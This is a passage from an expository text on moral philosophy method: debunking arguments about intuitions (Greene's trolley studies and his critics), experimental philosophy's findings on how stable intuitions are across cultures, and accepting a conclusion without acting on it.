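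A successful debunking argument doesn't show that P is false, and P may have other support. If we completely debunk an intuition against a conclusion, the intuition's likelihood ratio becomes 1, and the premises keep whatever support they had before.

### The trolley and the footbridge

The best-known attempt to debunk a moral intuition concerns two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen. In the first, you are the driver and can hit a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the second, you are on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. You can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where the trolley will kill him but his body will stop it.

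Most people would hit the switch but not push the stranger. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of online survey participants, 74% of the standard sample said yes to hitting the switch and 26% to pushing the stranger. Among less experienced participants, the figures were 83% and 22%. Other surveys have found more support for pushing. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming community in Nicaragua, puts the usual figures at about four-fifths for the switch and about half for the push.

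Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies both judgements. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues instead studied people's brain activity as they made these judgements. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) describes the experiments in detail. Greene hypothesised that emotion produces the judgement against pushing, while slower, calculating thought produces the judgement in favour of hitting the switch. More generally, he linked emotion to deontological judgements, which forbid certain acts even when they would do the most good, and calculation to utilitarian ones.

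Participants lay in a brain scanner, read roughly 60 dilemmas and pressed a button after each to say whether the act it described was appropriate. About a third of the dilemmas were "personal", a third were "impersonal" and a third had no moral content. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and didn't just redirect an existing threat. Nine people took part in each of the two experiments published in 2001, and 32 more in a study published in 2004. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in two areas associated with abstract reasoning.

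In the 2001 paper, Greene's team also reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one, which suggested that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction. But the personal dilemmas included some easy questions, such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly said no to these. When Greene's team reanalyzed the data without them, they found no reliable difference. Easy questions can produce a gap like this on their own. Suppose ten people all say no to an easy question in 3 seconds, then split evenly on a hard one, each taking 7 seconds. The average yes takes 7 seconds and the average no takes 4.3, even though yes and no answers to the hard question took equally long.

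Berker reports other problems. Activity in one brain area associated with emotion predicted the *utilitarian* answer to personal dilemmas. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, a majority thought only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas used in both of the first experiments set a utilitarian option against a deontological one. In a 2008 study, participants who had to do a demanding mental task at the same time took longer to give utilitarian answers, as Greene predicted, but didn't give fewer of them.

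Dale and Gawronski (2022) argue in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that the stories have a more basic problem. In both, the utilitarian choice is to act and the alternative is to do nothing. A person who would hit the switch even to save only one life isn't trying to save the greater number, but the experiment counts their answer as utilitarian. Gawronski and his colleagues therefore use four kinds of dilemma, in which a moral rule either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. They can then estimate separately how much people's answers depend on consequences, on moral rules, and on a general preference for inaction. Dale and Gawronski argue that results from this method count against Greene's pairing of deontological judgement with emotion and utilitarian judgement with reasoning.

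### Singer's conclusion and Berker's objection

Greene suggested an evolutionary explanation for his findings. Our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved a strong aversion to such violence. Switches that kill people at a distance are too recent to provoke it. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a killer used a method that existed a million years ago or one from the last two centuries. He concluded that we should discount the intuition against pushing the stranger.

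Berker objects that this argument relies on another moral intuition, that it makes no moral difference how "up close and personal" a harm is. No brain scan could establish that premise, and once Singer has it, he doesn't need the scans. If the judgement against pushing responds to something irrelevant, we should discount it whether it comes from emotion or from reasoning. Berker also rejects the simpler argument that emotional judgements are less reliable, since to show that they are, we would first have to know which moral judgements are right.

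According to Dale and Gawronski, Greene accepted in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010) that his argument needed such a premise. But experiments could still tell us something we didn't know. Suppose a study finds that a company's managers prefer tall candidates for desk jobs. To criticise them, we need the premise that height is irrelevant to desk work, but without the study we wouldn't know there was anything to criticise. Similarly, nearly everyone already agrees that it doesn't matter in itself whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch. If experiments showed that the use of muscle power explains the judgement about the footbridge, people who oppose pushing would have to take that seriously.

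Berker agrees that nobody reasonable thinks the use of bare hands matters in itself, but he doubts that people are responding to it. In a case by Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can save them by pushing the turntable round, but the turntable will then hit and kill a bystander. This counts as a personal harm under Greene's original test, but Kamm thinks it is permissible, and Greene has conceded that the test doesn't work. In 2009 his team proposed that people object to intended harm that uses the force of the agent's own muscles. However, the participants who objected were often the ones who didn't accept that killing the one person was certain to save the five.

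The surgeon case is a problem for the muscle explanation too. If that explanation accounted for why people object to the transplant, they should object much less to a surgeon who presses a button and lets a machine remove the young man's organs, which seems unlikely.

Even if muscle power explains why people judge the two trolley stories differently, we don't know which judgement is mistaken. Greene has asked whether we are too sensitive to muscle power on the footbridge or not sensitive enough to it at the switch. The second possibility is serious, because by 2008 Thomson had come to believe that a bystander must not turn the trolley, although its driver may.

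### Unfamiliar problems

In 2014 Greene gave another argument, which was meant to show which judgement to trust:

1. We should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that evolution, culture and personal experience haven't prepared us for it.
2. Many important moral problems, such as climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar.
3. Deontological judgements mostly come from automatic reactions, and utilitarian ones from conscious reasoning.
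4. So we should trust utilitarian judgements more when we face these problems.

The argument doesn't require us to decide whether muscle power matters. Dale and Gawronski direct their evidence at the third premise. The first premise is reasonable but hard to apply. A grandmaster can usually tell at a glance who is winning in a position no one has played before, because its important features are familiar. Nobody has ever had to stop a trolley with a stranger's body, but people have plenty of experience of others who want to hurt someone for a supposedly good cause. To say whether that experience prepares us for the footbridge case, we would have to know what it has taught us to react to.

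Greene thinks disagreement can warn us that an intuition may be unreliable. If two people agree about the facts but their gut reactions conflict, at least one of them has reacted wrongly, and both should be more cautious. That is a reason to think harder, but conscious reasoning also needs a starting point. We can work out that five deaths are more than one, but we can't conclude that only the number of deaths matters unless we already accept a principle that implies this.

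### Street's argument and how far it spreads

The philosopher Sharon Street applies evolutionary debunking to all our beliefs about value. Kahane explains that she starts from natural selection's enormous influence on these beliefs. Creatures that think their own survival is worth pursuing leave more descendants than creatures that welcome death. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

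Street argues against realists about value. If they say that natural selection led us towards the truth about value, they are giving a poor scientific explanation, since we can explain why parents care for their children without assuming that they ought to. If they say instead that selection had nothing to do with that truth, then most of our beliefs about value are probably wrong. Vavova explains the worry in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*: evolution shaped our eyes and ears too, but we have no similar reason to expect it to have made our values accurate. An animal that can't see where a cliff ends may fall off it, but being wrong about what is valuable needn't harm its chances of having offspring.

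Street thinks that value depends on our attitudes, and that realism is therefore false. She doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. Richard Joyce, who gives a similar argument about morality, concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, but thinks we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a fiction.

Kahane uses this wider argument against Greene and Singer, who want to debunk only some moral intuitions. Utilitarians believe that pain is bad and that we should help other people. Both beliefs have obvious evolutionary explanations, so if such explanations discredit the judgement about the footbridge, they should also discredit the utilitarian principle that conflicts with it.

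Singer replies that evolution would lead us to help our relatives and people who return favours, but not to care equally about everyone, so impartial concern must come from reason. Kahane answers with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his garden. Someone could point out that his grass is nothing special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if it is pointless to count the grass in one garden, it is just as pointless to count all of it. Similarly, if evolution has given us an unjustified concern for a few people, we don't justify that concern by using reason to extend it to everyone. A utilitarian might say that we know pain is bad because we feel it. That could explain how I know that my own pain is bad for me, but I would still need a reason to care about yours.

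Another reply is that evolution doesn't explain all moral beliefs equally well, since they vary a great deal between cultures and periods. We could therefore lower our confidence in each belief according to how strongly evolution seems to have influenced it. Kahane accepts that the argument might then not undermine every moral belief. But he thinks it would still undermine many of the most basic ones, and he sees no reason to expect utilitarianism to survive.

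A realist can also question the causal premise. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. A competent mathematician's genes and upbringing don't fully explain why she believes a theorem, because she also understood the proof. Similarly, if people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, evolution and culture don't fully explain their moral beliefs. Street would ask how creatures shaped by natural selection came to recognise such reasons, and the comparison doesn't answer that. But she faces a similar question, because her argument relies on the philosophical principle that a belief loses its justification if its causes don't track the truth, and it is no easier to explain how we evolved to recognise that principle.

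People who agree with Street that value depends on attitudes avoid the problem, because they don't believe in independent moral facts for an intuition to track. Kahane points out that they can ignore Greene's and Singer's arguments for the same reason.

Debunking an intuition is less likely to cast doubt on our other moral judgements when the debunking doesn't appeal to evolution. We can distrust a slave owner's judgement about slavery because it served his interests, and still trust moral judgements that don't serve the interests of those who make them.

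### What it takes to explain an intuition away

It is easy to invent a plausible history for almost any intuition. Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, sets three conditions that an explanation has to meet before it can discredit one:

1. The psychological claims in it are true.
2. They predict that people would have this intuition.
3. They don't depend on the intuition's being true, so people would have it even if it were false.

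Suppose someone seems to remember that the video game character Sonic collected gold coins. In fact he collected gold rings, and Mario, a character from a different game, collected coins. If the person has mixed up the two games, this explains the memory and gives us a reason to ignore it.

Ichikawa thinks that philosophers often fail to meet the first condition. For example, suppose I know that Manchester United won because I read it in *The Times*. I haven't seen *The Guardian*, but I know that it reports the result too. It seems to follow that I know that either both papers correctly reported a win or *The Guardian* made a mistake. Yet I don't seem to know this. John Hawthorne suggests that the "either/or" claim seems unknown only because it is useless. If I learned that *The Guardian* had reported a defeat, I would start to doubt *The Times* rather than conclude that *The Guardian* was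 wrong. But "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island" is useless in the same way, and people readily agree that they know it. Hawthorne could limit his explanation to a narrower group of claims, but then he would have to show that people are mistaken about that group, which is what his opponents deny.

Ichikawa is more impressed by Tamara Horowitz's explanation of why killing seems worse than letting die. It starts with two choices. In the first, you receive $300 and can either take another $100 or toss a coin for $200 or nothing. Most people take the $100. In the second, you receive $500 and can either give back $100 or toss a coin to decide whether you give back $200 or nothing. Most people toss the coin. Both choices are between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500, but people dislike losses more than they value equal gains.

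Horowitz thinks we make the same mistake about lives. If six people are drowning and you can save either five of them or the other one, either rescue looks like a gain. If you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road, his death looks like a loss, so we give it more weight.

Her explanation doesn't fit the trolley case very well. The workman on the side track is also safe until the driver hits the switch, so his death should look like a loss too, but most people approve of hitting the switch. Aversion to losses might still account for part of the intuition. Another difficulty is that treating the two gambles differently is clearly a mistake, since they offer exactly the same options, while the two rescues differ in whether you kill somebody. Whether it is a mistake to care about that difference is the question in dispute.

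We don't always need to explain an intuition away before rejecting it. Geologists know that the Earth is more than a million years old, and they can say that many people are wrong about this without knowing why those people make the mistake. Ichikawa thinks a philosopher with good reasons for a theory can admit that it has a counterintuitive consequence and accept that consequence, and that this is better than offering a weak explanation of the intuition. An explanation is most useful to someone who is torn between two intuitions and has no other way to choose between them.

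### Debunking the premises too

A debunking argument can apply to both sides of a dispute, though people usually look for suspect causes behind the judgement they want to reject. Singer suggests that many people think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Friedrich Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own concern for everyone's welfare as a leftover from the same religion.

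Huemer's explanations of why the repugnant conclusion seems repugnant are also guesses until somebody tests them. A critic could similarly guess that mere addition appeals to us because we think about the extra people, who are glad to be alive, and forget to compare the two populations as wholes. If both guesses are right, the arguments for and against the repugnant conclusion each lose some support.

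Agreement among philosophers can also have a suspect cause. Tim Mulgan points out that many undergraduates aren't convinced by the experience machine as an objection to hedonism, and that few of those students go on to graduate school. If he is right, philosophers would mostly agree about the machine whether or not hedonism was true.

If we discredit an intuition, we should also reconsider any principle that people accepted because it fitted that intuition. Kahane makes this point about Kant's moral theory, which can't justify a judgement about killing if such judgements are our only reason for believing the theory. The same applies to utilitarianism when someone accepts it because of their intuitions about rescues.

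### Questions to ask about an intuition

- What evidence is there that this cause produces the intuition, apart from the fact that the story sounds plausible?
- Does the cause also predict what people say about similar cases, including cases where they judge differently?
- Would people have the intuition even if it were false?
- Does calling the cause irrelevant depend on a moral claim, and would someone who trusts the intuition accept that claim?
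- Could the same kind of explanation discredit the premises of the argument?
- If we ignore the intuition, what other reasons are there to believe or reject the claim?

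## Testing intuitions by agreement and stability

Besides looking for the cause of an intuition, we can check whether other people share it and whether they still have it in different circumstances. If people's answers depend on where they grew up, or on what they read a minute earlier, some of those answers are probably wrong, even if we don't know which. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical intuitions with surveys and experiments, have run such checks since about 2000. Several of their best-known early results did not replicate when other researchers repeated the studies.

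### Knowledge in different cultures

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, warned that much of what philosophers had written about knowledge would be seriously undermined if intuitions about knowledge varied in certain ways, and reported evidence that some do. The course handout *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007) describes their surveys of Rutgers University undergraduates, whom they grouped by Western, East Asian or South Asian descent. One story was a Gettier case, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that a thief stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with another American car. Most of the Western students denied that Bob knows Jill drives an American car, but most of the East Asian and South Asian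 students did not.

Kim and Yuan (2015), in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition*, repeated the survey and found no such difference. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and others gave two Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and participants in all four countries tended to deny knowledge. Machery and a larger team found the same tendency among 2,230 people. Stich helped produce both the original finding and the evidence against it, so the later result is hard to attribute to bias against the original.

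Even if the 2001 result had held up, it would not have shown that the Western students were wrong. Suppose you and a stranger each judge cases like this correctly 80% of the time, and your errors are independent. If you disagree about a case, the chance that you are right falls to 50%. But if you are right 95% of the time and the stranger only 60%, it falls only to 93%. Disagreement between two groups therefore lowers our trust in one group's judgement much less if that group is better placed to judge, for example because its members understand the story better or have less to gain from a particular answer. The groups might also not disagree at all, if the word one of them uses for "know" has a slightly different meaning.

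### Knobe's case for stability

Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern of intuitions found in one group also appeared in others. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, adds that passing circumstances have little effect on intuitions either. Stable intuitions can still conflict. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe describes three intuitions about luck that he has all the time, even though they can't all be true. They are that someone whose behaviour causes no harm deserves little blame, that someone who behaves in exactly the same way but causes harm deserves a lot, and that a difference in outcome can't by itself affect how much blame a person deserves.

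Free will is one of Knobe's main examples. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked people from many countries whether anyone in it could have free will. 47% said yes and 53% said no, so about half of the participants were wrong, whichever answer is right. But when Knobe reanalysed the data, he found no significant difference between regions of the world in how people were split, so the puzzle about free will doesn't seem to be peculiar to one culture.

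Gender makes little difference either. Toni Adleberg and colleagues tested fourteen cases in which philosophers had suspected that men and women have different intuitions. They found a difference in only one, about a brain in a vat. That difference appears to be real, since a later survey of 720 people found it again.

In 2004, Machery and his colleagues seemed to find a large cultural difference in intuitions about names. They used a story by Saul Kripke, in which John has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem. In fact a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. Most philosophers think that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about the thief. The Western participants were divided, but a strong majority of the Asian participants thought he was talking about the man who proved the theorem. Researchers have since run many more studies with this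 story and others like it. When Knobe combined the data, 56% of Western responses and 45% of Asian ones agreed with most philosophers.

This 11-percentage-point difference is small compared with the disagreement within each culture. If one answer is right for everyone, at least 44% of the Western responses were wrong. Philosophers who worried in 2004 that people on another continent might not share their intuition should have worried at least as much about disagreement within their own culture.

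### Stich and Machery's reply

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking in his 2019 paper. They list 100 studies that did find demographic differences, with more than 40 million participants. Three studies account for nearly all of these participants, but the other 97 still have over 93,000. Stich and Machery accept that several findings from the 2001 paper, and from a 2013 paper on gender, failed to replicate, and they leave those findings out. They argue that replicators chose these two papers because the papers openly challenged the way philosophers work. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies on Knobe's list.

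Stich and Machery's list shows that differences exist, but not that they are common or large, because it includes only studies that found a difference and doesn't give their sizes. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect a difference too small to matter. Stich and Machery also count personality and thinking style as demographic features. One entry is a survey of 8,778 people, and its title says that intuitive moral judgements are robust across gender, education, politics and religion. Another comes from a footnote in Kim and Yuan's paper, which found no cultural difference in its main result.

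Knobe argues in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that one study can show both a difference and a striking similarity between groups. For example, adults are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if it was harmful. Alan Leslie and colleagues told young children about a boy called Andy who brings home a frog without caring how his friend Janine will feel about it. Most of the three-year-olds couldn't understand that he didn't care, but the four-year-olds could, and they were already more likely to say that Andy upset Janine intentionally than that he made her happy intentionally. Children and adults don't give identical answers, but it is surprising that they share such an odd pattern.

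Knobe has the better evidence about culture and gender, at least for the cases researchers have examined most closely. Stich and Machery are right about personality and thinking style, as Knobe accepts. One measure of thinking style uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. In the free will study, 42% of participants with the lowest score on such puzzles said nobody in the determined universe could have free will, compared with 63% of those with the highest.

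We might use correlations like this to work out which group is better placed to judge. People who score well on the puzzles also give more utilitarian answers to trolley dilemmas, which a utilitarian might count in favour of those answers. But so do people with more psychopathic traits. Some later research, which measured the attraction of good consequences and of moral rules separately, found that people with more empathy are more drawn to rules but no less drawn to good consequences. We can't use these findings to choose between the answers until we decide whether empathy helps people to see what is wrong or only makes them reluctant to do what is right.

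### Disgust, reflection and other passing influences

In 2008 psychologists reported that a bad smell could make people's moral judgements harsher, and in 2011 another team reported the same of an unpleasant drink. If so, a person's judgement about the surgeon might depend on what they had just smelled or tasted. The table, which follows Knobe's account, shows four well-known results and what other researchers found when they repeated the experiments with more people. In the table, d is the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

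| What the researchers varied | Original result | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Washing hands after a disgusting film scene | d = −0.85 | d = 0.01 |
| Drinking something bitter instead of something sweet | d = 1.22, with 57 people in the whole study | Negligible, and in the opposite direction, with 1,137 people |
| Reading a clear case of knowledge, or of its absence, before an unclear one | Barely significant (p = 0.048) | d = −0.07 across three studies |
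| Solving puzzles with misleading answers before judging moral dilemmas | Barely significant (p = 0.05) | d = 0.14, not significant, with 729 people |

Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin also combined 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants. The average effect was only 0.11, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. People who are easily disgusted do condemn some things more often, so disgust may still play a part in these judgements. But making someone feel disgusted for a few minutes seems to have almost no effect on what they think is wrong.

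The unclear case in the table's third row is about a man called Truetemp. Without his knowledge, a surgeon has put a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, and participants were asked whether he knows it. Stacey Swain and colleagues reported in 2008 that people were more likely to say he does after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times and found no such effect, and an even larger study with 1,626 people didn't find one either. The participants disagreed about Truetemp, and many were unsure, but the spread of answers was almost the same whatever they had read before.

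Despite these failures, when a team led by Florian Cova repeated 40 studies from across experimental philosophy, about 70% of them replicated. Knobe reports that the figure was 90% for studies that changed the wording of a case. But hardly any of the studies that changed only the participants' circumstances have replicated, in this project or elsewhere. A failed replication can also be mistaken. Machery and others later showed that one of the project's replications, of a study on love and names, failed because its sample was too small to detect a real effect.

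### Order and wording

Some judgements depend on the order in which people consider the cases. People who have just considered pushing a stranger off the footbridge are more likely to say that it is wrong to switch the trolley to the side track. Considering the switch first has much less effect on what people say about the footbridge, and in many studies it has none.

According to Knobe, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found in 1996 that reading the transplant case first changed how people judged the switch case, but reading the switch case first didn't change how they judged the transplant. This is awkward for a utilitarian trying to use our approval of the switch to discredit our disapproval of the surgeon, because the approval is less stable.

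We can't tell from an order effect which order produces the better judgement. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann suggest that people who read about the switch mostly think about saving the five. In their view, the footbridge makes people think about the person who will die, and they then notice the workman on the side track as well. As this theory predicts, they found no order effect for a case in which you save three people by pushing them out of the trolley's way, but the push leads to someone else's death. If they are right, the footbridge may have corrected an oversight, or it may have made people pay too much attention to one of the six possible deaths.

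Changes of wording can be easier to interpret. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease, described either by how many people would live or by how many would die. The facts are the same under both descriptions, so a person whose choice changes with the description has made a mistake under at least one of them.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed experiments on moral framing effects in 2016 and estimated that about 80% of judgements stay the same when the order or wording changes. If the other 20% switch between right and wrong, and both versions are equally common, framing alone makes 10% of all judgements wrong. An intuition with no other source of error would still be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The true error rate from framing could be higher, because an experiment that compares two groups detects only the net change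 and misses switches in opposite directions that cancel out. Framing also affects some cases much more than others, so we can't tell from an average how far to trust a particular judgement.

### Are philosophers better judges?

Philosophers often reply that surveys of the public don't matter, because philosophers have more practice at judging such cases. They compare this to physics, where nobody tests a theory by asking undergraduates whether it seems right. This reply, called the expertise defence, holds that philosophers' intuitions can be reliable even if other people's are not.

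Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested part of this idea in 2012 by giving pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected the judgments of all three groups about equally. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so a philosopher's reflective equilibrium may depend on which case they considered first. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no better than other academics at resisting the effects of order and wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion did no better. Making people wait and think about other ways to describe the case didn't help either.

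This is strong evidence that philosophical training doesn't protect people from these particular effects. Philosophers could still be better in other ways, such as noticing what a story stipulates, although they were no better at this in Löhr's experience machine study. Knobe reports that reflective people are more likely to agree with philosophers about Gettier cases, which is some evidence that careful thought leads people to the same judgement.

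If philosophers have special expertise, they should sometimes disagree with other people, and they do. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors in the sciences and humanities, including 75 philosophers, and to 224 people without advanced degrees. They then gave 835 academics, including 129 philosophers, and 112 other people a case in which somebody mentions a sceptical doubt. Stich and Machery report that the philosophers' answers differed dramatically from everyone else's in both studies. Starmans and Friedman suggest that studying philosophy may narrow the range of theories people accept and create an "echo chamber". An echo chamber and real expertise would both make philosophers' answers unusual, so the difference alone doesn't favour either explanation.

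Cappelen, in *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, defends philosophers without claiming that their intuitions are special. He thinks their judgements about cases depend on reasons, which a survey of other people's answers doesn't address. His example is a story by Stewart Cohen. Smith looks at his itinerary and says he knows his flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, worry about a misprint and decide he doesn't really know. Cohen gives reasons for his view of who is right. He argues, for instance, that if Smith knows, Mary and John ought to be able to say, "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago, but we need to check further."

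Cohen rejects this remark because he finds it hard to make sense of, but we can ask other competent speakers how a sentence sounds to them. Stories like Cohen's convinced many philosophers that whether someone counts as knowing something depends on how much is at stake. David Rose and colleagues then asked 3,530 people in 19 countries about a case of this kind, and found virtually no evidence that the stakes affect whether people attribute knowledge. Their survey gives Cohen a reason to doubt that he is describing how people normally use the word "know", though it doesn't answer his other arguments.

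To test whether surveys record only snap reactions, Markus Kneer and colleagues tried to make people reflect more by delaying their answers, paying them, asking for their reasons or prompting them to think analytically. None of this changed their answers in four cases where the public disagrees with most philosophers. This makes it less likely that these people disagreed with philosophers only because they answered too quickly, though an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show what years of study would do.

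### When everybody makes the same mistake

Agreement on a claim is good evidence for it only if people would be less likely to agree on it if it were false. Witnesses who saw an accident from different places support one another's accounts, which they wouldn't do if they had all heard about it from the same friend. Similarly, if people in every country inherited the same bias, surveying more countries won't reveal it.

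Suppose there is a 10% chance that some universal feature of the human mind would make everyone have a certain intuition even if it were false. Then the intuition's likelihood ratio can't be higher than 10, even if every person on Earth shares it. Finding the intuition in twenty more countries rules out explanations based on local custom, but it doesn't rule out a universal feature of the mind.

Some widespread patterns in people's intuitions look like mistakes. Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in seven countries about features that laws are supposed to have, such as being public. In each country, people agreed more readily that some actual laws lack such features than that there *could* be laws without them. But anything that exists is possible. Some of them may have taken the question about possible laws to be about what should count as a law. If not, people in all seven countries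 made the same logical error.

In another case, a mayor believes that signing a contract will affect the people of his town in a certain way. Someone has secretly swapped the contract, but the new one happens to have the same effect. Western participants tend to say the mayor knew he would have this effect if it is harmful, but not if it is helpful. Knobe reports that Yuan Yuan and Minsun Kim found the same pattern in China and South Korea. It is hard to see why doing harm should give the mayor more knowledge. If it doesn't, people in three very different societies share a bias, and further surveys will only confirm that they have it.

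### Stable judgements, stable divisions and fragile judgements

For someone who wants to use an intuition in a reductio, it matters whether most people share it and whether their answers change with circumstances. The results for the main cases are:

| Case | What most people say | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and transplant | The surgeon may not operate | Not when people read about the switch first |
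| Pushing a stranger off the footbridge | It is wrong | Little or not at all with order |
| Switching the trolley | It is permissible | Yes, after the footbridge or the surgeon |
| Several Gettier cases | The person lacks knowledge | Not between the four countries in Machery's study |
| Truetemp | No clear majority | Not with order |
| Free will in a determined universe | Nearly an even split | Not between world regions, but it varies with thinking style |
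| What "Gödel" refers to | Nearly an even split | Slightly between cultures |

Even the stable judgements have passed only some tests. Starmans and Friedman's results suggest that people disagree about some Gettier cases, and nobody has tested every wording of the surgeon case.

The judgement about the surgeon has held up well in tests of agreement and stability, so it is harder to dismiss on those grounds. A utilitarian can still argue that it reflects a bias people everywhere share, but needs the kind of evidence for that bias that a debunking argument requires. Anyone who relies on people's approval of flipping the switch should at least check whether people still approve after thinking about the other cases. A philosopher who uses a case like Truetemp as a counterexample should expect many readers not to share the intuition, however carefully they read the story.

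## Accepting a conclusion without acting on it

Someone can test the intuitions on both sides of an argument, find nothing wrong with its premises, and still not want to live by its conclusion. Suppose a friend argues that a donation to research on space colonisation does far more good than the same donation to a vaccination charity, and you can't fault the argument. You could respond in four ways:

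| Response | What you think of the conclusion | What you do |
|---|---|---|
| Believe and act | It is true | Give to space research |
| Believe without acting | It is true | Give to vaccination anyway |
| Suspend judgement | You have no opinion | Whatever you would have done before |
| Reject | It is false, even if you can't find the mistake | Give to vaccination |

The last three responses may all lead to the same donation, but how your friend could change it depends on which response you gave. If you reject the conclusion, your friend has to find better evidence for it, but if you already believe it, more evidence won't help and your friend has to find out what is stopping you from acting on it.

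Believing a conclusion without acting on it can be hypocritical, as when someone agrees a donation would save lives but spends the money on a better car. It can also be sensible. If you are 95% sure a wild mushroom is edible, you may well believe it is and still be right not to eat it, because a meal isn't worth a 5% chance of being poisoned.

### The train to crazy town

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared following philosophical arguments to riding "a train going to crazy town". In her comparison, some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, get off before the argument that the future could contain so many people that preventing human extinction matters more than anything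 else. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, stay on, but they may face stranger conclusions further along.

The blogger Sam Atis, for example, accepts that the surgeon should operate and that the repugnant conclusion is true, but not that we should keep pressing a button when each press has a 51% chance of doubling all the well-being in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected well-being by 1.02. After ten presses, expected well-being is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840.

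In *Getting on a different train*, McLaughlin doubts that Atis can get off there. The conclusion at each stop seems to follow from the same premise, that we should weigh everyone's experiences and preferences impartially, so a passenger who has accepted that premise has no principled reason to get off at one stop rather than another.

But the stops depend on different premises. The surgeon may operate only if the young man's rights don't outweigh the greater good. The repugnant conclusion depends on how we count people who might never exist. The button case depends on the rule that we should maximise expected value, and a commenter on McLaughlin's post pointed out that a utilitarian can reject that rule. A passenger can therefore get off by rejecting the premise needed for the next stop, though rejecting it will usually have strange consequences too.

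### McLaughlin's impossibility claim

McLaughlin also has a more general argument, which he takes from a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. It says that no moral theory can meet all three of these conditions:

1. It can rank any two options.
2. More well-being makes an option better, and this doesn't fade away as the amounts grow.
3. Some differences in other values, such as rights or freedom from torture, are so important that no amount of well-being can outweigh them.

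Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except well-being, and we keep adding well-being to B without changing anything else. Either B eventually becomes better than A, which violates the third condition, or A remains better however much we add. If A remains better, the additions must be worth less and less, which violates the second condition.

For example, let A's advantage be worth 100 points. If every happy life added to B is worth 1 point, B overtakes A after 101 lives. If the first life is worth 1 point and each later life is worth 1% less than the one before, B never catches up, because even infinitely many lives would add up to only 100 points. But after the first thousand lives, billions more would together add less than a hundredth of a point. An effective altruist who wants to help as many people as possible can't accept giving those lives so little value.

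One compromise is to count the second life as 1/2 of a point, the third as 1/3, and so on. The total has no upper limit, but B would need about 10⁴³ lives to overtake A. This theory protects rights in any situation we are likely to face, though it also implies that a billion lives are worth only about one and a half times as much as a million.

The argument also assumes that all values fit on one scale of ordinary numbers. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is infinitely bad can rank every option, count every life equally and still forbid the surgeon to operate. McLaughlin accepts that this view is consistent but thinks it helps little with the button, which puts everyone at risk but involves no murder. A rule against ever risking lives would forbid almost everything, and a rule against only this gamble would look ad hoc.

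McLaughlin would give up the first condition, and is more than 60% confident in a view of this kind. On this view, as we add well-being to B, we reach a point where neither option is better and no common measure can settle the choice, so we have to use our judgement about the particular case. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that it can be principled to draw a line somewhere even if there is no principled place to draw it.

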